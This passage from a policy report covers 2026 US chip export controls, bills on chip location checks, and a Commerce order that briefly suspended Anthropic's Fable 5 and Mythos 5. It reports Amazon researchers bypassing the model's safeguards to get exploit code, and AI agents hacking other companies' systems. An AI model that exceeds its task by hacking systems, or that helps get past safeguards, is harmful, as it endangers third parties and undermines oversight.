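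Deliveries were still negligible in mid-July (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). By then, the delay was mostly on the Chinese side. ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s in August, after Beijing began granting import licenses case by case. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), each company had to keep most of the chips it could buy under its US license outside the mainland. *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* (Tom's Hardware) notes that this meant Hong Kong, which does not have enough power to run them.

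*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, is the most detailed account of the bottleneck. The table lists its figures next to the American allowance.

| Stage | Approximate number of H200s |
| --- | --- |
| US allowance for ten approved companies, at up to 100,000 each | up to 1 million |
| Chinese import approvals expected in July 2026 | under 200,000 |
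| In Hong Kong awaiting import approval, November 2026 | 600,000 |
| Received by each of several large internet companies | 10,000 |

The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Kress said H200 sales to China made up less than 1% of the company's $89 billion data center revenue in the quarter that ended in July. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of chips to China under license in the next quarter, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which also carries Reuters reporting. Together, these sales total less than $3.3 billion, enough for about 120,000 H200s at $27,000 each. If 600,000 are in Hong Kong, Nvidia has probably not yet recorded most of them as sales.

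On November 17, Kress, by then interim chief executive, said that Nvidia was no longer shipping H200s and other chips of that generation to China under license. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Beijing's refusal to approve large imports is an obvious reason. Kress had also said in August that these sales lowered Nvidia's profit margin. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned the week before, and BIS had issued new chip rules on November 16. Nvidia also set up a board committee to oversee export controls, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

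Nvidia may lose little by stopping. The $2.4 billion was about 2% of the $107.6 billion in data center revenue it reported for the quarter. AsiaOne reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, weaker Nvidia chips that comply with the export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion.

### Is the payment a price, a tax or a security measure?

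The H200 payment is legally a tax because it is an import duty. But Trump announced it as a payment for permission to sell the chips, which is a more accurate description of how it works, because BIS will not otherwise let Nvidia sell them.

The payment does not appear to be a security measure, because the rate is the same for low-risk and high-risk buyers and the money is not set aside for inspections or enforcement. The 25% charge is also far too low to reduce the number of chips China buys, though a high enough charge could. In October, sellers on the mainland were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier. That is over $100,000 per chip, about four times the price reportedly offered to Chinese buyers.

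Trump gave mostly economic reasons for the policy. He said it would support American jobs and manufacturing and benefit taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The benefit to taxpayers was modest, at most about $820 million over the two quarters if customs collected the full 25% on everything Nvidia reported selling.

That seems too little to have driven policy on its own, and The Information did not report that revenue was the reason Kessler hurried his staff. The precedent is more worrying, because if officials can sell permission for one chip, other companies have reason to offer money for the next one, and a future administration may find it hard to give up the income. The Treasury's revenue from the duty also doesn't depend on what happens after the chips leave. If the H200s in Hong Kong came through the United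 States as BIS requires, the duty was due when they entered the country, whether or not Beijing ever lets them in.

### Dependence on American chips or help for a rival

When the administration allowed H20 sales to China again in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology while the United States kept its better chips for itself. Kessler made a milder version of this argument for the H200, saying in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Huang told an interviewer in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", Technopolis News reported.

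Supporters make the same lock-in argument for exports elsewhere, except that here Washington could also use China's dependence by threatening to cut off supply. Events in 2026 partly support this argument. Chinese companies clearly still want Nvidia's chips, since they paid triple the earlier price and ordered 3 million weaker ones.

The Chinese government also understands that buying American chips can create dependence, and it controls the imports. In July, officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, but should use Chinese processors first for running models. Chinese chips are weakest at training. Beijing was therefore using American chips to fill a gap while reserving the larger market for Huawei and other domestic suppliers. American threats to cut off supply may also have weakened the dependence that makes them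 effective, since Chinese buyers saw from the April 2025 restriction how quickly their supply could stop.

Critics argue that the chips help a rival build better models, and some members of Congress want to reverse the sales by law. Bloomfield and Gordon write that American chips helped Chinese developers catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI, and that recent Chinese models were only a few months behind in July 2026. They also blame swings in policy, because China can stockpile equipment whenever the rules are loose.

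The licensed H200s do not explain that progress, because ByteDance and Tencent did not receive any until August. Models released before then must have used older stock, domestic chips, smuggled chips or chips rented abroad. Training and releasing a large model usually takes months, so the effects of the H200 sales may not be visible until 2027.

Training a model with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the Biden framework, takes roughly 2.9 million chip-days on H100s or on H200s, which have the same processor. A Chinese company with 10,000 H200s would need almost ten months. If it could use its whole reported US allowance of 100,000 chips in one cluster, it would need about a month. Measured by TPP, the 600,000 chips reportedly in Hong Kong equal about 160,000 of Nvidia's B300s, which is the top of IFP's estimated range for Huawei's entire output in 2026.

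The critics are therefore right to be concerned about the American decision, even though few of the chips have reached Chinese data centers. BIS's conditions would have allowed far more H200s into China than Beijing did. If Beijing approves the imports, the chips in Hong Kong could add about as much computing power as a year of Huawei's production.

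## Bills in Congress and the checking of chip locations

Trump did not need Congress to allow the H200 sales, because the Export Control Reform Act lets the executive branch decide which chips need a license and which applications to approve. Since May 2025, members of both parties have proposed bills that would write conditions on chip exports into law, so that a president could not drop them in a deal with Beijing. The bills' best chance of passing is as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than 50 years, so a measure that gets into the final text will very probably become law.

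| Bill | What it would do | Main supporters | Main opponents | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GAIN AI Act | Give American buyers the first chance to buy advanced chips | Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren; Microsoft and Amazon | Nvidia and the White House | Dropped from the defense bill in December 2025 |
| Chip Security Act | Require checks on where exported chips are | Senators Tom Cotton and Warren; Representative Bill Foster | Semiconductor Industry Association | Agreed for the 2027 defense bill |
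| Remote Access Security Act | Let BIS control the use of chips over a network | Representative Mike Lawler and most of the House | 22 House members | Passed the House in January 2026; the AI OVERWATCH Act has language on the same problem |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of the best chips to China for a time and let Congress review others | Senators Banks, Dave McCormick and Warren | Nvidia and AMD, at least until September 2026; Beijing | Agreed for the 2027 defense bill |

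### American buyers first

The GAIN AI Act would have required a company selling advanced chips to China or another country of concern to certify that American customers had already had the chance to buy them. This commercial condition would have helped American startups waiting for chips, but it would not have affected how Chinese buyers used the remaining chips.

Nvidia said its foreign sales did not deprive Americans of chips, a claim that was more plausible in 2025 than during the chip shortage of 2026. Nvidia lobbied against the bill with White House backing, and negotiators left it out of the final defense bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Banks later said the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat the proposal.

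A month after the bill failed, BIS put a similar condition into its H200 rule, but BIS can remove it by issuing another rule. By November 2026, Nvidia itself was endorsing "first and best access" to leading chips for customers in the United States and allied countries, according to Martin (2026), *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. This is looser than the bill's requirement, and it gives buyers in allied countries such as Germany the same priority as American buyers.

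### A ban, a review period and rented chips

The AI OVERWATCH Act would bar American companies from selling chips of Nvidia's Blackwell class to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. BIS already presumes it will deny export licenses for these chips, so the ban would change little at first, except that Trump could no longer offer them to Xi at a summit. If the ban becomes law in December 2026 and lasts only the minimum, it will end in June 2028, about seven months before Trump's term does.

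For sales of other advanced chips, presumably including the H200, Congress would get 30 days to block a license. This power is limited because, under a 1983 Supreme Court decision, Congress can overrule the executive only by passing a measure that the president can veto. Congress has had a similar review period for large arms sales for decades and has never used it to block one. The notice may matter more than the power to block, because members would learn about a large sale before the chips shipped.

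The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to the activities that BIS can control. The 2018 law lets BIS control exports and transfers of an item, but a chip that a Chinese company rents over a network never moves, so it is doubtful that the rental counts as either. The House passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate does not appear to have passed it separately. McCormick has backed language in the AI OVERWATCH Act aimed at Chinese companies that use chips in foreign data centers.

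BIS issued a rule on the subject in November 2026 without waiting for Congress to pass a law. The rule gives Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards, as Wang reported in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* (2026). Nvidia has asked Congress to provide "statutory authorization" for the rule, which suggests that the company sees some doubt about BIS's legal authority. A court challenge would be harder to win once Congress had authorized the rule.

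### The 2027 defense bill

Senator Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act included in the Senate's version of the defense bill in July 2026, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act were part of the same effort. Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

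The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls with American ones. Negotiators softened the servicing provision, so ASML would need American permission to maintain restricted machines in China rather than being banned outright from doing so.

By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or weaken the chip provisions (Mills, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, 2026), an approach that had worked a year earlier.

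It became much harder in November, after news reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had an affair with a technology executive whom US officials believe to be a Chinese spy. Her former employer is under investigation for smuggling Nvidia chips into China. Huang resigned, and the board reinstated him 11 days later. *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026), a Reuters report in the Deccan Chronicle, said the allegations were likely to help the three measures.

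Opinion on the right was split. Tiahrt (2026), a former Republican congressman, wanted Congress to keep the chip measures out of the NDAA to avoid harming the industry, in his column *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*. Scissors and Wong (2026) argued in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* that Washington could not claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes for China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions (ABC News, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026). His position is compatible with a ban on Blackwell chips, but less so with a congressional review of H200 sales.

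The last holdout was Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that he first signaled support on December 3, the day Huang testified before his committee. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three measures. As of December 4, they were expected to release the final text within days, and both houses still had to vote on it.

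Trump could veto the bill, but he would be holding up defense policy to protect chip sales to China, and Congress overrode his veto of a defense bill in his first term. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggests he may have to bargain.

### What the Chip Security Act asks for

The AI Action Plan only asked agencies to "explore" location checks. The Chip Security Act would require some kind of check but let the Commerce Department decide which kind. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version requires exported advanced chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has diverted them. Signals that reveal a chip's location would qualify, as would periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's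 site.

The department would have a year to impose this requirement, up from 180 days in the May 2025 draft. Within the same year, it would also have to require companies to tell BIS when a check fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, or when there are signs of tampering.

Stronger mechanisms could take much longer, because the department would have two years to study them and up to two more to require them. The committee also changed "shall" to "may", so the department could decide to do nothing. A bill that passes in December 2026 might produce basic checks by the end of 2027 and stronger ones around the end of 2030, if at all.

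Rehman, who has no legal training, also objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, and that a company with warning can move chips before inspectors arrive. Her criticism of the wording is fair, though the quoted text does not prevent the department from ordering unannounced visits. The bill permits the department to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user, but Rehman would require it to. BIS could hardly investigate a missing chip without such a record.

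### How a location check works

A remote check of a chip's location uses the time a signal takes to travel. It requires a chip with a secret digital key in its hardware and several trusted servers at known locations.

1. A server sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and stops the clock. The signature shows that the reply came from that chip's key, and because the number is random, nobody can prepare the reply in advance.
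4. The server multiplies half the elapsed time by the speed of light. The chip cannot be farther away than that.

If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has 5 milliseconds to travel each way. Light travels about 300 km per millisecond, so the chip is at most 1,500 km from the server. In optical fiber, light travels only about 200 km per millisecond, which lowers the limit to 1,000 km. The real distance is usually shorter because cables do not run straight and the chip needs time to sign.

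Suppose a chip's owner says it is in Johor, Malaysia, about 3,200 km from Taipei. If a server in Taipei gets a reply from the chip too quickly for the signal to have travelled that far, the owner's claim is false. The chip might be in Shenzhen, about 800 km from Taipei, or in Taiwan itself.

A smuggler who knows about the server in Taipei can add a delay to make the chip seem farther away, but no one can make a signal travel faster than light. A better test therefore uses a server close to the approved site. If a server in Singapore, next to Johor, gets a signed reply within 3 milliseconds, the chip is at most 450 km away. From Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, the round trip would take at least 17 milliseconds.

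A slow reply to the Singapore server would not prove that the chip was in China, because a busy network in Johor could cause the same delay. Regulators would still have to treat slow or missing replies as a reason to send an inspector. If regulators dismissed them as technical problems, a smuggler could avoid inspection by disconnecting the chip from the outside network.

### What the check misses

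Even in good conditions, the method is accurate only to about 20 miles, according to CSET figures in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal in fiber travels that distance and back in about a third of a millisecond, so small delays can affect the location estimate. The check cannot reliably tell two neighboring data centers apart, but this is a minor weakness if the purpose is to detect whether a chip has left Malaysia for China.

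Checking a chip's location cannot show who is using it, so chips in Johor that a Chinese developer rents remotely would pass every check.

Voltgrid News adds that a well-resourced adversary might be able to make a chip appear to be in a permitted place, for example by extracting the chip's key and putting the key in a machine near the server. That would be difficult to do for thousands of chips, but a government could afford to try.

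### Nvidia's software and its objections

Nvidia's position has changed a great deal since August 2025, when its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argued against "kill switches" and built-in controls that could disable a chip remotely. The company pointed out that its chips are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars, which anyone who broke into such a control could shut down. Nvidia also warned that customers would lose trust in American technology, and said it preferred software that the user controls, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs*.

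The security argument is strong against a remote off switch but much weaker against a location check, which only requires the chip to respond to a query. Software experts think Nvidia can verify locations without weakening the security of its chips, according to Reuters reporting cited by The Decoder. The committee's version of the Chip Security Act would also accept inspections, so it would not initially require Nvidia to build anything into the chip.

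The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster, a physicist and cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reported that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond when asked about his account.

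Nvidia's own software supports Foster's position. In December 2025 the company announced opt-in software for managing fleets of GPUs, which it released in 2026 as Fleet Intelligence. A small program on the customer's server reports the chips' health and inventory and cryptographically confirms their integrity. The system combines these reports with signal delays to estimate where the chips are, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

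On November 30, 2026, three days before Huang's Senate testimony, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use the tool. Neoclouds are companies that specialize in renting out GPUs. The software can help them prove a chip's identity and location in BIS audits. Nvidia did not give a start date, list the chips covered or say what would happen to a company that refused.

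Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs so far, few compared with the millions that American chipmakers produce in a year. The signed reports work only on Blackwell and newer chips, so they would not help find a smuggled H100 or H200. The new requirement also leaves out foreign companies that buy chips for their own use, and a front company could claim to be one of them. A law could cover every buyer and every supplier, including AMD.

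The concern about trust is harder to dismiss because China's cybersecurity agency has already questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors, and a government such as Malaysia's may dislike software that reports to an American company. Nvidia publishes the program's code, which lets customers check what it sends.

During a shortage, many buyers will probably accept it anyway. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the new American rules risk "vilifying an entire region". He also said that if promising to install Fleet Intelligence helps his customers get approval for chips, "by all means, we're going to do it".

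## Controls and commitments on AI models in 2026

The Trump administration has not made chips, export support or federal land depend on how developers test their models. But in June 2026 it used export controls to stop Anthropic from offering its two newest models to foreigners. It lifted the restriction 18 days later, after Anthropic added a safeguard and promised more cooperation. A June executive order and a September industry accord also deal with testing and security, but both are voluntary.

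### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, which is better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group of partners for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the public with more safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking.

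Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter. It required the company to get a license before exporting either model to any country or providing it to any "'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties.

Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. BIS usually publishes rules that apply to everyone, but it can also inform a single company that it needs a license. BIS gave two legal grounds in the letter, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the 2018 export control law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on items that might reach military intelligence users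 in countries such as China and Russia.

The official reason also came from the second ground. Lutnick cited a risk that such users would obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He apparently gave no supporting facts. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter contained no specific details of the concern.

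The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, because export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country. A French engineer's use of Fable 5 in San Francisco would count as an export to France. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore shut off both models for everyone. An order limited to users in China and Russia would probably have left most customers connected, since a company can block users by location more easily than by nationality.

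### What Anthropic and the government said

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code.

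Anthropic argued that if the government recalled models over narrow weaknesses like this one, no leading developer could release anything new. But it said officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

The government said much less in public. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling the reported weakness, which he said had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Officials depend on developers to react quickly to findings like Amazon's, so they could fairly complain about a slow or dismissive response. But a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the company had tested Fable 5 with the government before release and received its approval.

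Anthropic and the government were already in conflict before the June order. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. This does not show that the order was retaliation, since the Amazon report was real and the government lifted the order fairly quickly. But the Commerce Department published no evidence or criteria, so outsiders had no good way to rule out retaliation.

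### How the order ended

On June 26, Lutnick let a list of "trusted partners" and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. He reserved the right to change the license requirements, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. On June 30 he wrote that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 no longer needed a license, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

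By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. Anthropic said that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as quoted in CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*.

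Anthropic also made four commitments. It will give the government early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It will promptly report serious jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards), provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help develop a voluntary industry standard. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to proactively look for and address security risks.

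Anthropic offered government testers early access to its models, a safety condition, while it needed permission to serve foreign users. No other deal since May 2025 has come as close to trading an export permission for model testing. But Anthropic had already worked with the government on pre-release tests for nearly two years, so part of the commitment was not new. Its published commitments set no penalty for breaking them, and the government's main remedy would probably be another order.

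### The executive order of June 2

Ten days before the shutdown, Trump had signed an order that was supposed to make government testing of AI models voluntary. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had already agreed in May to let the government test their models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

The text of Executive Order 14409 is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Trump gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials also had to design a framework under which developers could:

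- ask whether a model under development is covered
- give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners
- choose those partners together with the government

A May draft would have given the government up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

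The tests cover only hacking. Trump did not ask for tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, although his AI Action Plan had included them. The order directs officials to protect the secrets of developers that share their models, but does not require developers to guard their model weights or report incidents.

A developer that takes part gets no chips, land, permits or export help in return. The order does not protect a model from later restrictions or create rights that a company could enforce in court. The main benefits are early warning of the government's concerns and some influence over who gets the model first.

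Trump included a clause in his AI cybersecurity order stating that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license or preclearance for releasing them. The clause applies only to that section, so it did not bar the Commerce Department from using a different law on June 12. Developers could still reasonably have read it as a promise not to require government approval. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, had already described the order as voluntary in form but with substantial procedures for reviewing models.

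### The accord of September 29

In September, after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems, Trump met technology executives at the White House. He signed an accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, and with Elon Musk, the founder of xAI. About 73% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

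Under the accord, each company sets up internal controls, monitors them, hires an independent auditor to check whether they work, and forms a board committee to review the auditor's reports. The companies also promised to work to ensure that their AI tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called the accord "morally binding". They note that the companies were already taking some of its steps or had promised to. The accord leaves room for its steps to become law later. Trump also spoke of naming about ten people to oversee the effort.

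An independent auditor could still be useful, especially if it tells the board about a problem that managers would have preferred to ignore. But each company writes the controls that the auditor checks, so a company with weak controls could pass by following them. The four steps send the auditors' reports to the board but do not require companies to publish them or send them to the government. They also do not give officials access to models, the main thing the June order offers.

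On the same day, Trump backed faster data center construction and said the companies would contribute more to local communities. None of the four steps makes that support conditional on a good audit result.

| | June 12 order to Anthropic | Executive Order 14409 | September accord |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testing | CAISI tested the safeguards before the order ended | Classified hacking tests and up to 30 days of government access | Outside audit of internal controls |
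| Security | No access for foreign nationals without a license | Shared work on finding and fixing software flaws | Promise to prevent unintended hacking |
| Reporting | License applications | No duty to report | Auditors report to the company's board |
| Binding? | Yes, with criminal and civil penalties | No | "Morally" |
| Chips, land, permits or export help at stake? | Only permission to provide the two models to foreigners | No | No |

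### What removing the model-weight classification means

Under the diffusion framework, BIS's list of controlled items had a separate entry for the weights of the most advanced closed models. The entry had a published threshold, so developers could tell in advance whether a model was covered. BIS removed the entry in November 2026.

Daily practice changed little because nobody had been enforcing the entry, but BIS gave up its claim that sending such weights abroad requires a license. An American developer can now generally put its best model's weights in a data center in Abu Dhabi without meeting the framework's security standards. Other rules still apply to embargoed countries, blacklisted companies and military uses, and a contract or chip license may require some protection for the weights.

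Developers have strong commercial reasons to protect a new model from theft. They have less reason to pay for defenses against a foreign intelligence service, because much of the harm would fall on other people if one stole the model.

Removing the entry does not prevent another order like the one in June, because Lutnick did not use the entry, which was still in the regulations then. It would have fit poorly, since people who use Fable 5 over the internet never receive its weights. Mayer Brown notes that the letter treated the model itself as the controlled item and access to it as an export, both of which were new. The regulation on military intelligence users also covers any item under US export rules, whether or not the item has its own entry.

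The government has therefore dropped the published part of its model policy, which developers could plan for, but it can still issue orders by letter. A developer that sued over a future letter might point out that BIS had considered and abandoned a general control on models, but this would help only a little if the order was based on a specific threat.

### How strong is the government's hand?

The June shutdown suggests that Washington still has a lot of power over developers. Anthropic had filed for a stock market listing at a valuation of more than $900 billion, yet disabled its main new product within hours of receiving the letter. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The government achieved this with a request rather than an order. The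 law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) argues that the threat of such orders makes the voluntary framework coercive in practice.

This power comes from the companies' need for foreign customers and employees, not from the federal spending whose decline Bloomfield and Gordon describe.

The legal basis is weaker. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that are still on its website, BIS said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The House's vote for the Remote Access Security Act suggests that many in Congress think BIS lacks the authority to control remote access. Two Democrats and two Republicans asked Lutnick whether he had skipped an interagency and public notice process that the 2018 law requires for controls on emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier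 Model Export Controls* (2026)).

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but the withdrawal may have left the court with little to decide. A developer that won a future case might still lose business, because a ruling could take months and rivals would release newer models in the meantime. The legal doubts therefore weaken the government's position less than they would in an industry where products change more slowly.

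Orders like this also have drawbacks for the government. The shutdown took Mythos 5 away from people who defend American computer systems, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked officials to reverse it. The order also could not affect Kimi K2.7, which found the same flaws, because a Chinese company controls it.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to find out which foreign employees can reach advanced models through their systems. If developers and their customers build reliable nationality checks, the government could block foreigners without cutting off Americans. A narrower order like this would cause less disruption, and officials might be more willing to use the power.

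### Does it reward good practice?

Anthropic had done much of what the government might want from a careful developer. It had spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards with American and British officials and outside groups, and it had accepted more false alarms to make the model harder to misuse. It still lost access to its market, while weaker models with the same abilities stayed on sale. A rival would learn from this that officials can be alarmed, but would not learn how much testing they consider enough.

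The order may also have discouraged people from reporting weaknesses, after Amazon's finding led to a worldwide shutdown. A researcher who finds a small flaw in a model their employer relies on may now hesitate to tell the government, and a developer may prefer to fix a problem quietly.

Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, called this "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". He wrote on LinkedIn that the Biden administration's proposed rules were flawed but at least predictable, CyberScoop reported. He added that the same agency that stopped Fable 5 allows chip sales to China in return for a share of the proceeds.

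Supporters of discretion can reasonably reply that a new model may have an ability that no published rule anticipated, and that officials may have only days to act. Publishing the exact hacking tests could also help developers train models to pass them, or show attackers what to look for. The order also led Anthropic to fix the reported weakness and OpenAI to consult the government before a wide release.

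These are good reasons to keep an emergency power, but they do not explain why the Commerce Department published no criteria. It could say what kind of evidence would lead to an order, how long a developer has to respond and what would get the order lifted, without revealing the tests.

Anthropic has proposed a scale that shows what such criteria might look like. It scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many different attacks it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's technique would score very low on the first measure because other models could already do the same work. Anthropic designed the scale after the dispute and has an interest in a lenient one, so the government would need to set its own thresholds. Even under a stricter version, officials would have had to explain why they restricted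 Fable 5 but not GPT-5.5.

Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish technical limits for worrying models in its temporary category for newly identified items. Every developer would then face the same limits, and BIS could reward careful developers by exempting those that pass government tests and protect their weights. The June executive order offers no such exemption, and a developer that gives the government 30 days of access to its model can still receive a letter on the day the model goes on sale.

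## The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the diffusion framework on November 19, 2026, 18 months after it promised not to enforce it. The rescission is in the last part of a new BIS rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Most of the rule concerns Chinese companies renting American chips in other countries, a practice the administration had largely left alone. The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

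BIS issued the rule as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public can comment. The comment period runs until January 19, 2027. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, notes that agencies often reserve this procedure for emergencies. BIS had been working on the problem for a long time, but it released the rule only days after a scandal over diverted chips reached Nvidia's top leadership.

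### Rented chips and the Megaspeed case

Before November 2026, American export rules did not stop a data center in Malaysia from renting chips to a company in Shenzhen. BIS had held since 2009 that its regulations did not cover such services, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The May 2025 policy statement warned only about training linked to weapons or military intelligence. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, published by the Institute for Security and Technology, calls cloud access "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot import the chips.

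Since 2023, a Chinese company has needed a license to own advanced chips anywhere in the world. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that some exporters wondered whether this requirement still applied after BIS stopped enforcing the framework. In guidance dated May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed that it did, though honest operators of existing data centers could keep running them. By that summer, a Chinese developer needed a license to put its own H100s in Malaysia but could rent the same chips from another company there without one.

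Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company, became the best-known case. It has supplied Chinese companies with computing power from Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Investigators suspect it of diverting advanced chips to China, which was illegal even under the old rules. It is also suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access, which the old rules mostly allowed (McQue, 2026, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*). Johnson writes that press reports put its chip deals with Nvidia at $12 billion.

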